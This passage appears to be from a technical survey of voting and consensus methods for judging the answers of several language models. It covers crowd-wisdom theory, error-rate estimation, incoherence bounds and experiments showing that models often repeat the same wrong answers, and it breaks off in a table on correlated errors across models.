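Asking voters how sure they are does not solve the problem. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) prove this in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* with two questions: whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it isn't; the capital is Harrisburg) and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). Their imaginary voters reason perfectly and start from the same prior probability. Each updates it on one private piece of evidence and votes accordingly.

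| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of yes | 58% | 33% |
| Share voting yes if the answer is yes | 95% | 67% |
| Share voting yes if the answer is no | 67% | 17% |
| Right answer | no | yes |
| Actual share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of each yes voter | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of each no voter | 83% | 83% |

The two questions have identical votes and confidences but opposite right answers, so any rule that uses only votes and confidences must get one of the questions wrong.

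*Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) states the limit for AI agents that each pass or reject a document before a human expert sees it. Suppose the agents' verdicts depend on the document only through something they share, such as a summary of it. If 80% of the documents with a given summary are relevant, no rule can judge those documents with more than 80% accuracy, however many agents vote.

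The verdicts also give no information about how summaries relate to relevance. If a single agent passes each document with probability 0.7, its accuracy is 70% if all the documents are relevant and 30% if none are. A majority of 101 such agents passes almost everything, so its accuracy could be anywhere from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. Without outside information, adding agents makes the verdict more stable but widens the range of its possible accuracy.

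### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

A record of votes on many questions contains more information than the count on a single question. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, used such records to estimate individual error rates without knowing the true answers. They applied the method to patient records, where many entries are subject to error.

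The simplest case has three models and yes-or-no questions. Let model i be right with probability p_i, whichever answer is true, and let the models' errors be independent once the truth is fixed. Two models agree when both are right or both are wrong. If we write a_i = 2p_i − 1 for a model's skill above chance, then

2 × (agreement rate of i and j) − 1 = a_i·a_j.

Call the left side c_ij. The three pairs give three equations, which imply a_1² = c_12·c_13/c_23. Suppose the first model agrees with each of the others on 66% of questions, and the other two agree with each other on 58%. Then a_1² = 0.32 × 0.32/0.16 = 0.64, so a_1 = 0.8 and the first model is right 90% of the time. The same calculation shows that the other two are each right 70% of the time.

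However, 0.64 has two square roots, 0.8 and −0.8. Accuracies of 10%, 30% and 30% produce the same agreement rates as 90%, 70% and 70%, with every answer reversed. Agreement rates alone can't distinguish these two cases, so people usually assume that voters are better than chance.

The full model allows more than two answers and error rates that depend on the true answer. The usual way to fit it is the EM algorithm, short for expectation-maximisation, which *SkillAggregation* (2024) writes out for yes-or-no questions:

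1. Start each voter's accuracies at random values between 0.5 and 1.
2. For each question, use these accuracies to compute the probability that the answer is yes.
3. Recompute each voter's accuracies by comparing its votes with these probable answers.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the accuracies settle.

The starting range builds in the assumption that voters are better than chance. The second step uses the formula from *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019), in which an answer's probability is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of each vote if that answer is true. Suppose the 90% model says yes and both 70% models say no. With equal priors, the odds of yes are 9 × (3/7)², or about 1.65 to 1, so the more accurate model outweighs the other two. With the reversed accuracies, the same votes favour no.

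*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) proves how fast a version of this estimator converges. Such proofs assume that the statistical model holds, and the estimate can be badly wrong if errors are not independent. Suppose three models share a misconception on 20% of questions, where all three give the same false answer. On the rest, each is independently right 87.5% of the time. Each model is then right on 70% of all questions, and any two agree on 82.5%. The formula gives a² = 0.65, which implies an accuracy of 90%, because it counts every shared misconception as a correct answer.

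A check of fit would not catch this error. If yes and no are correct equally often, the fitted model predicts that all three voters will agree on 73.75% of questions, exactly the observed rate. With more voters, the votes can show that a single hidden factor does not fully explain them. But as Chang and Zhang point out, the method estimates error rates relative to a hidden factor, and the votes cannot be used to test whether that factor is the truth.

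*A Bayesian Approach Towards Crowdsourcing the Truths from LLMs* (Yao, Mathew and colleagues, 2024) extends the model to language models. Its method treats the probabilities that language models give to answers as noisy evidence of truth, estimates each model's reliability and calibration, and accounts for how answers relate in meaning. On three question-answering datasets, it was better than existing methods at identifying true answers and at declining to give false ones. Those datasets came with answer keys, so the result is evidence that the assumptions were good enough there, but a user with a new kind of question has no such evidence.

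### Grading models by their distance from the consensus

In HUMBR, Fang and colleagues propose a simpler way to grade models. They would track each model's "Divergence Score", its average distance from the consensus, and use it to estimate the model's error rate. If a model kept deviating, the system would flag it for retraining or give it less weight.

Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, derives what such a distance measures. The paper is about ordinary trained classifiers, but the derivation is simple counting and works for any set of questions with two possible answers. Let β be a model's error rate, δ the error rate of the consensus, and s the share of questions on which both are wrong. The model differs from the consensus exactly when one of them is wrong and the other is right, so the distance is

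D = β + δ − 2s.

A model's distance from the consensus is its error rate plus the consensus's error rate, minus twice the rate of errors they share. Suppose three models are wrong on the same ten questions out of 100, making the consensus wrong on those ten, and a fourth model is wrong on five others. The first three models have a distance of 10 + 10 − 20 = 0%, and the fourth has a distance of 5 + 10 − 0 = 15%. Fang and colleagues' proposal would give the most accurate model the worst grade and reduce its weight, although it is the only one that could have corrected the others.

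The distances also give an average error rate of 3.75%, but the true average is 8.75%. An error rate estimated this way would make HUMBR's failure bound too optimistic for the errors that matter most.

For free text, the distance also depends on style. In the records example, the correct draft C was further from the chosen draft than the false draft D was, so a model that usually writes like C would look worse than one that gets the number of years wrong.

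The distance can still be useful when the consensus is reliable. Nikolaou proves that D differs from the model's true error rate by at most δ, for any number of possible answers. The consensus can be wrong only where at least half of the voters are wrong, so δ is at most twice their average error rate. Nikolaou ran experiments on 15 datasets with errors added to the training labels, using the consensus of 19 classifiers of several types. Classifiers were chosen by a score that combines distance from the consensus with how much a classifier's predictions vary between training samples. On average, their error rate was 0.3 points above that of the best available classifier, compared with 1.4 points for classifiers chosen by an ordinary check against held-out labels containing the same kind of errors.

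One remedy for near-copies is to give each cluster of similar models a single vote. In the example above, this would leave two voters and a tie on the ten questions, which is better than a confident mistake. Single votes don't help when different models learn the same bias from their data. If the training data wrongly record a fifth of the true "no" cases as "yes", with no errors the other way, Nikolaou's formula implies that well-trained classifiers will all predict "yes" whenever the true probability of "yes" exceeds 37.5%, instead of 50%. They will make the same mistakes even though none is a copy of another, and testing them against labels with the same bias will not reveal those mistakes.

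### Disagreement proves errors, but agreement does not rule them out

When a question has only one correct answer, two different answers can't both be right. If the largest group of matching answers contains m of N candidates, at least N − m candidates are wrong. Among the eight answers about the Brooklyn Bridge, five of which said 1883, at least three had to be wrong whatever the true year was.

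Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, apply this idea to computer programs. They ask a model for several programs that do the same task, run them on the same inputs, and compare the outputs. They call the probability that two programs give different outputs the model's *incoherence* on the task. Two programs can differ only if at least one is wrong, and the probability of that is at most twice the error rate. Therefore

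error rate ≥ incoherence/2.

We can tighten the simpler bound a little. Two independent programs are both right with probability (1 − error rate)², and when both are right they give the same output. The error rate is therefore at least 1 − √(1 − incoherence). If two programs differ 51% of the time, the error rate is at least 30%, compared with 25.5% from the simpler bound.

Both bounds require the task to have a single correct behaviour. Two programs that each return "any prime number above 100" can differ and both be right, just as two lawyers can summarise a statute correctly in different words. (The bound on distances by Tomov and colleagues handles partial differences, but it has the same direction.)

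Agreement gives no upper bound on error, because a model that always writes the same wrong program has an incoherence of zero. Valentin and colleagues measured how much this matters with 16 models from 2025 and earlier on MBPP and HumanEval, two collections of short Python tasks. They had each model write ten programs per task and ran the programs on about a thousand generated inputs.

| Average over 16 models | MBPP | HumanEval |
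|---|---|---|
| Incoherence | 12% | 5.6% |
| Error rate guaranteed by incoherence | 6% | 2.8% |
| Actual error rate | 30% | 10.5% |
| Error rate on tasks where no programs differed | 19% | 5% |
| Share of tasks with errors that disagreement exposed | 69% | 66% |

The actual error rate was four to five times the guaranteed minimum, which could happen only because programs often gave the same wrong output. Agreement was still informative, since the error rate was lower on tasks where the programs never differed. But even when ten programs agreed on every input tried, the error rate was 19%, which is much too high to treat agreement as proof.

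More programs exposed more errors, with diminishing returns. For OpenAI's GPT-4o on MBPP, disagreement exposed 40% of the tasks with errors when the model wrote two programs, 72% with ten and 81% with fifty. Sampling more randomly also raised this share, from 54% at the lowest setting tried to 81% at the highest. Some of that increase may come from extra, scattered errors that are easy to expose, so it does not mean the model became more reliable.

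Valentin and colleagues also ranked the 16 models by how many tasks showed any disagreement. This ranking correlated with the ranking by true errors at 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval. Disagreement can therefore work well for comparing models, at least when they repeat their errors to a similar extent. A new model that repeated its errors more consistently than the rest would rank too high.

### Asking voters to predict the vote

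To separate the Philadelphia and Columbia questions, Prelec and colleagues ask each voter to predict how others will vote. Their rule chooses the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that gets more votes than voters predicted.

Suppose 60% of people would say that Philadelphia is the capital if it weren't, and 90% would say so if it were. People know these two figures but not which case is true, so their predictions of the yes vote fall between 60% and 90%. Philadelphia isn't the capital, so the actual yes vote is 60%. This is less than predicted, so the rule correctly chooses no. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) gives the central step of the proof, that the average prediction always lies between the vote shares in the two cases.

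In the table above, the average voter predicts an 81% yes vote on Philadelphia and a 42% yes vote on Columbia. The actual yes vote is 67% on both, so the rule chooses no for Philadelphia and yes for Columbia. The predictions help because they contain information about how people would have voted in the other world.

With human voters, the rule made 21% fewer errors than majority voting across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. On the state capital questions alone, it made 48% fewer.

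The proof assumes a large number of voters who reason correctly, know how the vote would split in each possible world, and have evidence that is independent once the true answer is fixed. The evidence must also distinguish the possible worlds. If 95% of voters would say yes whether or not yes is true, they will predict a 95% yes vote, and neither answer will be surprisingly popular. Prelec and colleagues accept that the rule can return a false answer if the available evidence is misleading.

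Language models may easily fail these conditions. A model would have to know how other models tend to answer, and some models would have to know the correct answer even when it is less popular. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested polling-style methods on five benchmarks and found no consistent gain in accuracy, even with 25 times the compute of ordinary sampling.

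### Weighting models by their record

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, propose two rules for multiple-choice questions. Their Optimal Weight rule requires each model's accuracy x. With K options, it gives the model's vote a weight of

ln((K − 1)·x/(1 − x)).

A model at chance level, x = 1/K, gets a weight of zero. With two options, a 90% model has a weight of 2.20 and a 70% model has 0.85, so one 90% model outweighs two 70% models, as in the Dawid–Skene example. With four options, the weights are 3.30 and 1.95, so two 70% models that agree outweigh one 90% model. Independent errors are less likely to coincide when there are more wrong options, so agreement is better evidence that an answer is right.

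Ai and colleagues prove that no other rule using the same information is more accurate, provided the models' answers are independent given the truth. When all the models are equally accurate, the rule becomes ordinary plurality voting, so the weights make no difference for repeated samples from a single model.

Before voting, the method shuffles the option labels so that each model's errors fall evenly on the wrong labels. But shuffling doesn't make errors independent. Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time on four-option questions. Whether one errs doesn't depend on whether the other does, but each question has one wrong option that both choose whenever they err. They give the same wrong answer on 9% of questions, whereas the independence assumption implies 3%. Ai and colleagues extend their theory to dependent answers, but they derive the formula for the weights by assuming independence.

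Their second rule, Inverse Surprising Popularity, does not require knowing the models' accuracies. It uses a record, over many questions, of how often model i gives each answer when model j gives a particular one. For an option that model j chose, the rule uses this record to predict how likely model i would be to choose it if j had chosen something else. If i and j usually match, this prediction is low, so i's actual vote for the option exceeds it by a wide margin. The rule returns the option whose votes most exceed the predictions.

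For example, suppose two of four models are always right and the other two guess between two options. When they split two against two, the rule predicts 1.67 votes for the correct answer and 2.33 for the wrong one, so it chooses the correct answer. The rule is always right in this example, while plurality voting with random tie-breaking is right 87.5% of the time.

But exactly the same votes can arise in another world, where the first two models are copies of each other and guess together, the third is always right, and the fourth guesses on its own. In both worlds, the first two models always match, and every other pair matches half the time. Inverse Surprising Popularity again picks the matching pair's answer and is now right only 50% of the time, compared with 62.5% for plurality voting. All four models still do at least as well as chance, as Ai and colleagues require, so independence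 is the only assumption that fails.

Even under independence, Ai and colleagues prove only that, with this rule, the right answer's average lead over its predicted vote is at least as large as under plurality voting. A larger average lead usually helps, but it does not guarantee that the right answer wins more often.

They also prove that a version of ordinary surprising popularity does worse than plurality voting on the same measure. This version takes its predictions from the record over all questions instead of asking voters about the question at hand. The original rule worked on Philadelphia because the voters' predictions contained information about whether that question was a trap, and the overall record contains no such information.

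On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, both new rules improved on plurality voting for questions where at least two of four models had chosen the same wrong option. Plurality voting was right on 17% of these questions, Inverse Surprising Popularity on 19%, and Optimal Weight, with accuracies estimated from the models' answers, on 25%. All three methods were still wrong on at least three quarters of them.

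### What a random audit recovers

Chang and Zhang use an imaginary conference with 1,000 submitted papers to compare what different kinds of evidence can establish. Three AI reviewers pass 200 of the papers to human experts, who accept 120. The experts might have accepted anywhere from none to all of the other 800, so the reviewers could have found anywhere from 13% to 100% of the acceptable papers.

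The overlap between reviewers lowers the upper limit on the share of good papers they found. Among the accepted papers that the third reviewer did not pass, the first reviewer alone found 30, the second alone found 30, and both found 6. If their finds were independent, all three would have missed 30 × 30/6 = 150 papers. If the reviewers tend to find the same papers, as similar models probably would, they missed at least 150 and so found at most 44%. The overlap can't raise the lower limit of 13%, because there may be good papers that every reviewer would always miss.

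Experts can estimate the number of missed papers, without assuming anything about the AI reviewers, by reading a random sample of the other 800. With a sample of 192 papers, the estimate is within 50 of the true number, with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size of 473, but an exact calculation shows that 192 is enough. Neither sample size depends on the number of AI reviewers.

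A user of consensus selection can audit accepted answers in the same way. By Hoeffding's inequality, checking 738 randomly chosen answers against the ground truth estimates the rate of wrong consensus to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, regardless of how many candidates produced each answer. The sample has to include answers on which the candidates agreed completely. HUMBR flags only queries that fall below its consensus threshold, so people who checked only those would never see a false answer that passed it.

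## Experiments that sample one model repeatedly: do its errors scatter or repeat?

An audit measures how often a consensus is wrong but doesn't explain why, so researchers also ask one model the same question many times and compare each answer with the answer key. The draws are independent for a fixed question, so a large enough sample shows how often the model is right, which wrong answers it gives, and whether its most common answer is correct. When errors scatter, any wrong answer that wins the vote has only a modest share, whereas a repeated error can win with nearly every vote.

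Sampling one model repeatedly can't show whether a second model would make the same mistakes. Even if a model gives the same false date in all fifty samples, it may be the only model that gives that date.

### Fifty answers to each question

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people had collected for a graduate computer science course. These "runners" asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano, each question 50 times. About half of the 394 questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each. The rest came from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers below 1,000. The runners wrote their own prompts, and typically two or three of them put the same question to the same model.

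On the same GPQA questions, GPT-4.1's answers matched each other more often than GPT-4.1 mini's, but its winning answer was right about as often (48% of the time, compared with 52% for mini). Each run was a set of 50 answers. At least 80% of the answers matched in 77% of GPT-4.1's runs and 62% of mini's. In those runs, the winning answer was wrong 48% of the time for GPT-4.1 and 36% of the time for mini.

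Many of these errors persisted across different prompts. On 28% of the GPQA questions, every runner who tried GPT-4.1 got strong agreement on a wrong answer. A few of these cases may be mistakes in the answer key, since Ding found some questions that looked ambiguous or mislabelled.

Errors on AIME scattered more. The winning answer got 46% of GPT-4.1's samples on average, compared with 89% on GPQA, and it was wrong in 83% of the AIME runs. Ding notes that there was often no single wrong number that kept coming back. Agreement was accordingly a better guide to correctness on AIME, where its rank correlation with a correct vote was between 0.31 and 0.59, depending on the model and prompt. On GPQA it was between 0.20 and 0.38. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that stronger agreement always went with correctness, and 0 that the two were unrelated.)

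Samples can also agree on a multiple-choice answer for reasons that have little to do with its content. Ding shuffled the options of 48 GPQA questions and sampled the models again. GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer had the same content in every order on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Both models chose the letter D about 15% of the time, regardless of which option it labeled, compared with 25% for an even spread. Sampling a question fifty times with the options in a fixed order would not reveal this effect.

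A smaller check on three Claude models from Anthropic, with ten samples on each of 48 GPQA questions, gave similar results. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement questions. The samples are small, so these rates are rough.

Ding concludes that agreement is usable under some conditions. It worked better for models whose agreement was not already near the maximum. Asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step lowered the error rate of its high-agreement GPQA answers from 39% to 28%. Agreement also worked well for deciding when to stop sampling. Stopping once a consensus had formed reduced the number of samples from 50 to about 20 without increasing errors. But agreement was a poor guide to when to use a larger model. A system that sent low-agreement GPQA questions to GPT-4.1 got at most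 36% right, while using mini for everything got 40%.

Older and smaller models do worse still. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 answers to each GPQA question from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. The vote was wrong on 63% of the questions for Qwen and 69% for Llama. On 57% and 66% of all questions, respectively, voting was less likely than a single draw to give the right answer. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama, because accuracy rose a great deal on a minority of questions. Voting produces this pattern when the margin is negative on most questions and positive on the rest.

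Bahuguna also examined the probability Qwen gave its chosen letter when writing it. Even in samples that disagreed with the majority, that letter was typically more than 700 million times as probable as the next one. The scatter therefore arises earlier, in the reasoning before the answer. Within a question, the probability of the chosen letter did not distinguish right samples from wrong ones, so weighting votes by it would not correct the vote.

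### How concentrated the wrong answers are

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, reanalysed Ding's data and added five open models from the Qwen and Gemma families. They sampled these models with one fixed prompt, in four runs of 32 answers per question. They measured only runs in which a wrong answer won the vote. On GPQA, the wrong winner's average share of the votes equals their published agreement index multiplied by (1 − p)/3, where p is the accuracy of a single answer.

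| Model | Accuracy of a single answer | Wrong winner's average share | Share if errors spread evenly over the wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47% | 87% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49% | 77% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 39% | 73% | 37% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40% | 67% | 39% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% | 58% | 37% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 49% | 67% | 39% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 46% | 86% | 41% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 47% | 93% | 42% |

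The errors are far from evenly spread. When a model's vote on GPQA is wrong, most of its answers are usually the same wrong option. For Gemma 4 31B, a consensus threshold of 90% would accept many of these errors. On AIME, the GPT-4.1 models gave between 9 and 20 different answers per run on average, but the winning wrong answer still got two to three times the share it would have had under an even spread.

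Strong agreement on a wrong answer can arise in two ways. The question may have one attractive wrong answer, which each independent vote picks with high probability. Or the votes within a run may have something else in common that pulls them together. Zhang and colleagues separate the two as follows:

1. Set aside one run in which a wrong answer won.
2. From the other runs on the same question, estimate how often the model is right and how it divides its errors among the wrong answers.
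3. Simulate many runs of independent votes with these probabilities, and keep those in which a wrong answer wins.
4. Divide the winner's average share in the simulated runs by its share in the real ones.

A ratio of 1 means that independent votes with fixed preferences would produce all of the observed agreement. For the GPT-4.1 models, the ratio was 0.81 to 0.93 on GPQA and 0.59 to 0.78 on AIME. For the open models, it was between 1.00 and 1.06 in all ten combinations of model and test. The small excess over 1 comes from estimating the preferences with few votes. Zhang and colleagues ran the same calculation on simulated independent votes and got the same values to within 0.01.

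The result for the open models is expected, because fresh draws with one prompt are independent by construction. It confirms that a lopsided distribution is enough to make a single model's samples almost unanimously wrong, without any hidden dependence between them.

The remainder for the GPT-4.1 models probably comes from the runners' prompts. Suppose half of the runners' prompts lead a model to the wrong answer X nine times out of ten, and the other half lead it to Y just as often. Every run then shows 90% agreement. But pooling many runs gives X and Y about 45% each, so a simulation based on the pooled rates produces winners with barely half of the votes. When Zhang and colleagues let preferences vary between runs, their simulation more than accounted for the remainder on AIME. They caution that all the GPT-4.1 data came from many prompts and all the open-model data from one, so the comparison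 can't separate the effect of the prompts from that of the models.

Comparing pairs of runs supports the explanation based on prompts. For GPT-4.1 mini, the winning answer differed between two runs on 40% of GPQA questions and 82% of AIME questions. Even when at least 98% of the answers in the first GPQA run agreed, the other run had a different winning answer 17% of the time. Fifty matching answers to one prompt are therefore good evidence of what the model answers to that prompt, but weaker evidence of what it would answer to another.

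The open models scored only 1% to 22% on AIME in these tests. The much older GPT-OSS-20B reached 90% on AIME 2025 with unlimited votes, so these newer models probably answered with little step-by-step reasoning. Their errors may scatter differently when they reason at length.

### Unanimous errors on medical questions

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, studied the extreme case where every sample gives the same answer. They drew eight answers per question from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on four sets of multiple-choice medical questions.

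| Question set | All eight agree | Wrong when all eight agree | Unanimously wrong, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% | 8% |
| MMLU-Pro (medicine) | 59% | 17.7% | 10% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% | 12% |
| MedXpertQA | 29% | 79.0% | 23% |

Scattered errors could not produce these figures. Even a model that always chose at random among three wrong answers would give the same answer in all eight samples on only one question in 2,187. No consensus threshold can filter out these wrong answers, because all eight samples agree on them. On MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions, a unanimous answer was much more likely to be wrong than right.

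Wang and colleagues then tried to overturn each consensus with outside information. The model wrote search queries for evidence against its own answer, a search engine retrieved up to eight documents from a medical collection, and the model answered eight more times with those documents provided. The researchers instructed it to change its answer only if the evidence warranted it.

In one case, a patient who had been in hospital for a week after a stroke developed pneumonia. All eight samples named *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a common cause of pneumonia caught outside hospital. The search queries included the hospital stay, which the samples did not reflect. With the retrieved documents, all eight new answers correctly named *Staphylococcus aureus*.

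Most wrong majority answers stayed the same after the challenge. On the three main question sets, the majority changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases when it had been wrong and in 3.3% to 5.5% when it had been right. Control tests on MedQA indicate that the content of the documents caused the changes. The challenging prompt without documents changed no majorities, and irrelevant documents changed 1% of the wrong ones. Relevant documents with a neutral prompt changed 12% of the wrong majorities and 3.6% of the right ones.

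MedQA had 646 correct unanimous answers and 100 wrong ones. At the measured rates, the challenge overturned about 27 of the correct answers and 14 of the wrong ones. Adopting the new answers would therefore have lowered accuracy, even if all 14 had become correct. An overturned consensus is better used as a reason to decline to answer, because about a third of the overturned answers were wrong, compared with 13.4% of all unanimous ones. But declining on those 41 questions would have lowered the error rate on the rest only to about 12%.

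Results improved with a finer score that combined the number of new answers that kept the original choice with a measure of whether the eight written explanations supported one another. The system answered 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions, got 9.0% of those wrong, and left the rest unanswered. However, setting the cutoff for answering required calibration questions with known answers.

Two other models with 8 billion parameters also changed wrong answers more often than right ones. HuatuoGPT-o1, which has medical training, was wrong in only 6.2% of its unanimous MedQA answers. When challenged, it changed 15.4% of the wrong ones and 3.7% of the right ones. Llama-3.1-8B changed a much larger share, 54.2% of its wrong consensus answers but also up to 28.3% of the right ones.

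### Drawing the same chart eight ways

Khanbayov and Kurban varied the question's appearance, whereas the experiments so far repeated the same question. Their program, RENDEQ, draws the same data in eight chart styles that differ in font, colour, gridlines or plotting software. A question about the chart, such as which bar is tallest, has the same answer in every style, and the program computes that answer from the data. They tested three open vision models from 2024 and early 2025 (Qwen2.5-VL in two sizes and InternVL2-8B) on 1,050 charts each.

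All eight answers agreed on 27% to 41% of the charts, depending on the model. The shared answer was wrong in 8% to 14% of those cases, close to the rate on MedQA.

On questions where the most common answer was wrong, the errors tended to repeat. The median L, Khanbayov and Kurban's measure of dispersion, was 1.33 for both Qwen models and 1.50 for InternVL2, so their 1/L guarantee typically applies only when agreement exceeds 75% for the Qwen models and 67% for InternVL2. For example, L is 1.33 if all eight answers are wrong and six of them are the same.

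These medians make the guarantee look safer than it is. In 27% to 31% of the cases with a wrong mode, every wrong answer was the same, so L was 1 and no level of agreement could have certified an answer. L also depended on chart type. Scatter plots made up 150 of the 215 cases for the smaller Qwen model, and many of them had L at or near its minimum. A user who measured L on mixed charts and applied the threshold to scatter plots would accept far more errors than expected.

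Redrawing the charts did improve accuracy, whereas sampling repeatedly from one drawing did not.

| Model | One answer | Vote over eight samples of one drawing | Vote over eight drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.4% | 64.4% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 57.1% | 56.3% | 62.6% |
| InternVL2-8B | 56.3% | 57.6% | 62.4% |

If a model misreads a particular drawing, sampling that drawing again mostly repeats the misreading. A new drawing may not cause it, so pooling answers across drawings can change which answer is most common, as mixing two models can. But redrawing doesn't remove a misreading that occurs in every style.

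Most changes of style made no detectable difference. The main exception was the plotting software. Two drawings of a chart led to different answers 46% of the time if they came from different programs and 36% of the time if they came from the same one. In an earlier version of the experiment, a space in a folder name had stopped one of the two plotting programs from working, and the other had silently drawn every chart. In those data, agreement predicted correctness less well than the model's own token probabilities did, for all three models. After the fault was fixed, agreement was the better predictor for two models and tied for the third. Eight nominally different versions of a question can therefore produce nearly the same errors.

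### Training a model on its own consensus

Khanbayov and Kurban trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on its own most common answers, which might seem sensible if those answers are usually right. They used 250 charts of five types and labelled each with the majority of the model's eight answers. They held back two other chart types for testing. They ran the experiment five times, varying the random seed or the charts.

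Accuracy fell every time. When the model voted over eight drawings, its accuracy fell by 3.6 to 21.2 percentage points on the chart types used in training and by 10.4 to 27.2 points on the held-back types, even though agreement on the held-back types rose in every run. Training on the majority answer makes the most common answer more likely, whether it is right or wrong, and removes the scattered answers that would have exposed an error.

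Khanbayov and Kurban note that Kaya and colleagues reported gains from a similar method on ordinary images. The two results do not contradict each other, because the models, images and way of combining answers all differed. The method could well help where the most common answer is usually right. But a developer who tracked only the agreement rate would have mistaken the harmful runs for progress.

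### Varying the prompt

Redrawing a chart can change a model's most common answer, so changing the instructions might too. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tested this in AIMO 3, a competition in which programs solve 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems. The system ran OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B eight times on each problem and took a vote. Normally all eight attempts used the same prompt. In the mixed versions, some prompts told the model to try small cases first, work backwards from the conditions, or identify the type of problem before solving it. Nitarach hoped that different methods would lead to different mistakes.

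The standard version solved 39.3 problems on average over 21 runs. Three mixtures of prompts solved 40, 40 and 38, which also averages 39.3. The standard version's scores had a standard deviation of 1.7, so three mixed runs could not have revealed a gain of one problem, though they make a large gain unlikely. When all eight attempts used one of the alternative prompts, the scores were 37, 39 and 36. Each of these prompts was therefore probably a little worse than the original, and any benefit from more varied errors would have had to offset that loss.

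Chance can easily make the score from a single run misleading. When a prompt told the model to write code first, it solved 41 problems on the first run, then 38 and 34 when Nitarach repeated the test.

Nitarach explains the failure by arguing that random sampling had already removed the correlation between errors. The evidence is a set of 19 estimates of error correlation, each from one problem, all of which are negative. But the formula can give no other result. If v of N attempts are right, it takes the share of pairs in which both are right, v(v − 1)/(N(N − 1)), subtracts (v/N)², and divides by (v/N)(1 − v/N). This simplifies to

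−1/(N − 1),

whatever v is. The estimates are accordingly −0.5 for three attempts, −0.143 for eight and −0.067 for sixteen. They depend only on the number of attempts and contain no information about the model's errors. The calculation also had to leave out every problem on which all attempts were right or all were wrong, and those are the problems that would contribute most to a correlation across the whole test.

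The experiment does not show why these prompts failed to help. One plausible reason is that the instructions changed how the model approached a problem without changing which wrong answer it tended to give. Comparing the wrong answers under each prompt would test this.

Voting failed on some problems that the model could solve. According to the competition's organisers, 20 attempts by GPT-OSS-120B include at least one right answer on about 45.5 of 50 problems, and 100 attempts do so on about 49. Nitarach attributes the gap between these figures and the voting scores to right answers that were in the pool but lost the vote. That probably explains part of the gap, but 20 attempts also find more right answers than eight do. When a right answer loses the vote, a system needs another way to recognise it, such as checking it against the conditions of the problem. Switching to the smaller GPT-OSS-20B,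 still with eight attempts, lowered the average score from 39.3 to 31.0, a far bigger effect than any change of prompt had.

### Where one model's errors are sparse

Consensus selection does worst on hard questions, but easy ones can also cause errors. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tests whether leading models solve elementary tasks consistently, across repeated runs and close variants of each task, and reports that they still fail at some tasks people consider simple. A vote should fix an error that appears in only a minority of attempts, even if the wrong attempts all match, but it can't fix one that a model repeats in most attempts.

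Most of the experiments on hard questions used older or smaller models. GPT-4.1, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-8B date from 2025, and several of the small models from 2024. The newest were the Qwen3.5, Qwen3.8, Gemma 4 and Claude Opus 4.7 models from 2026. Stronger models will make fewer errors on GPQA or MedQA, but their remaining errors won't necessarily be more scattered. GPT-4.1's wrong answers on GPQA were more concentrated than those of its smaller versions, and the larger Gemma model's wrong answers were more concentrated than the smaller one's.

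"Sparse" therefore fits these results best when it means that few candidates are wrong, and only on questions the model usually gets right. Scattered errors are common on AIME, which has a thousand possible answers, but in most of the multiple-choice experiments, the model tended to repeat one wrong answer when the vote was wrong. All the answers were single letters, numbers or short labels, so these experiments provide no evidence about long drafts that each contain few errors.

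## Measurements across different models: do separately trained systems make the same mistakes?

A model that has learned a false date will usually repeat it no matter how often someone asks, so the obvious remedy is to ask other models. HUMBR uses four models from two developers, and its failure bound assumes that when one model gets a question wrong, the others are no more likely than usual to get it wrong. Researchers can check this assumption by giving many models the same questions and comparing their mistakes.

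### When two models are both wrong

The main measure is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. A four-option question has three wrong options, so two models that each picked one at random would match a third of the time. With ten options, they would match a ninth of the time. The measure leaves out questions that either model got right, because two accurate models agree on most questions by being right.

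*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) computes this share for every pair of models on two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one run by Hugging Face. The HELM questions have four options, and most of the Hugging Face questions have ten.

| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Matching wrong answers expected by chance | 33% | 13% |
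| Matching wrong answers found, on average | 60% | 42% |
| Pairs of models above chance | 97.5% | 100% |

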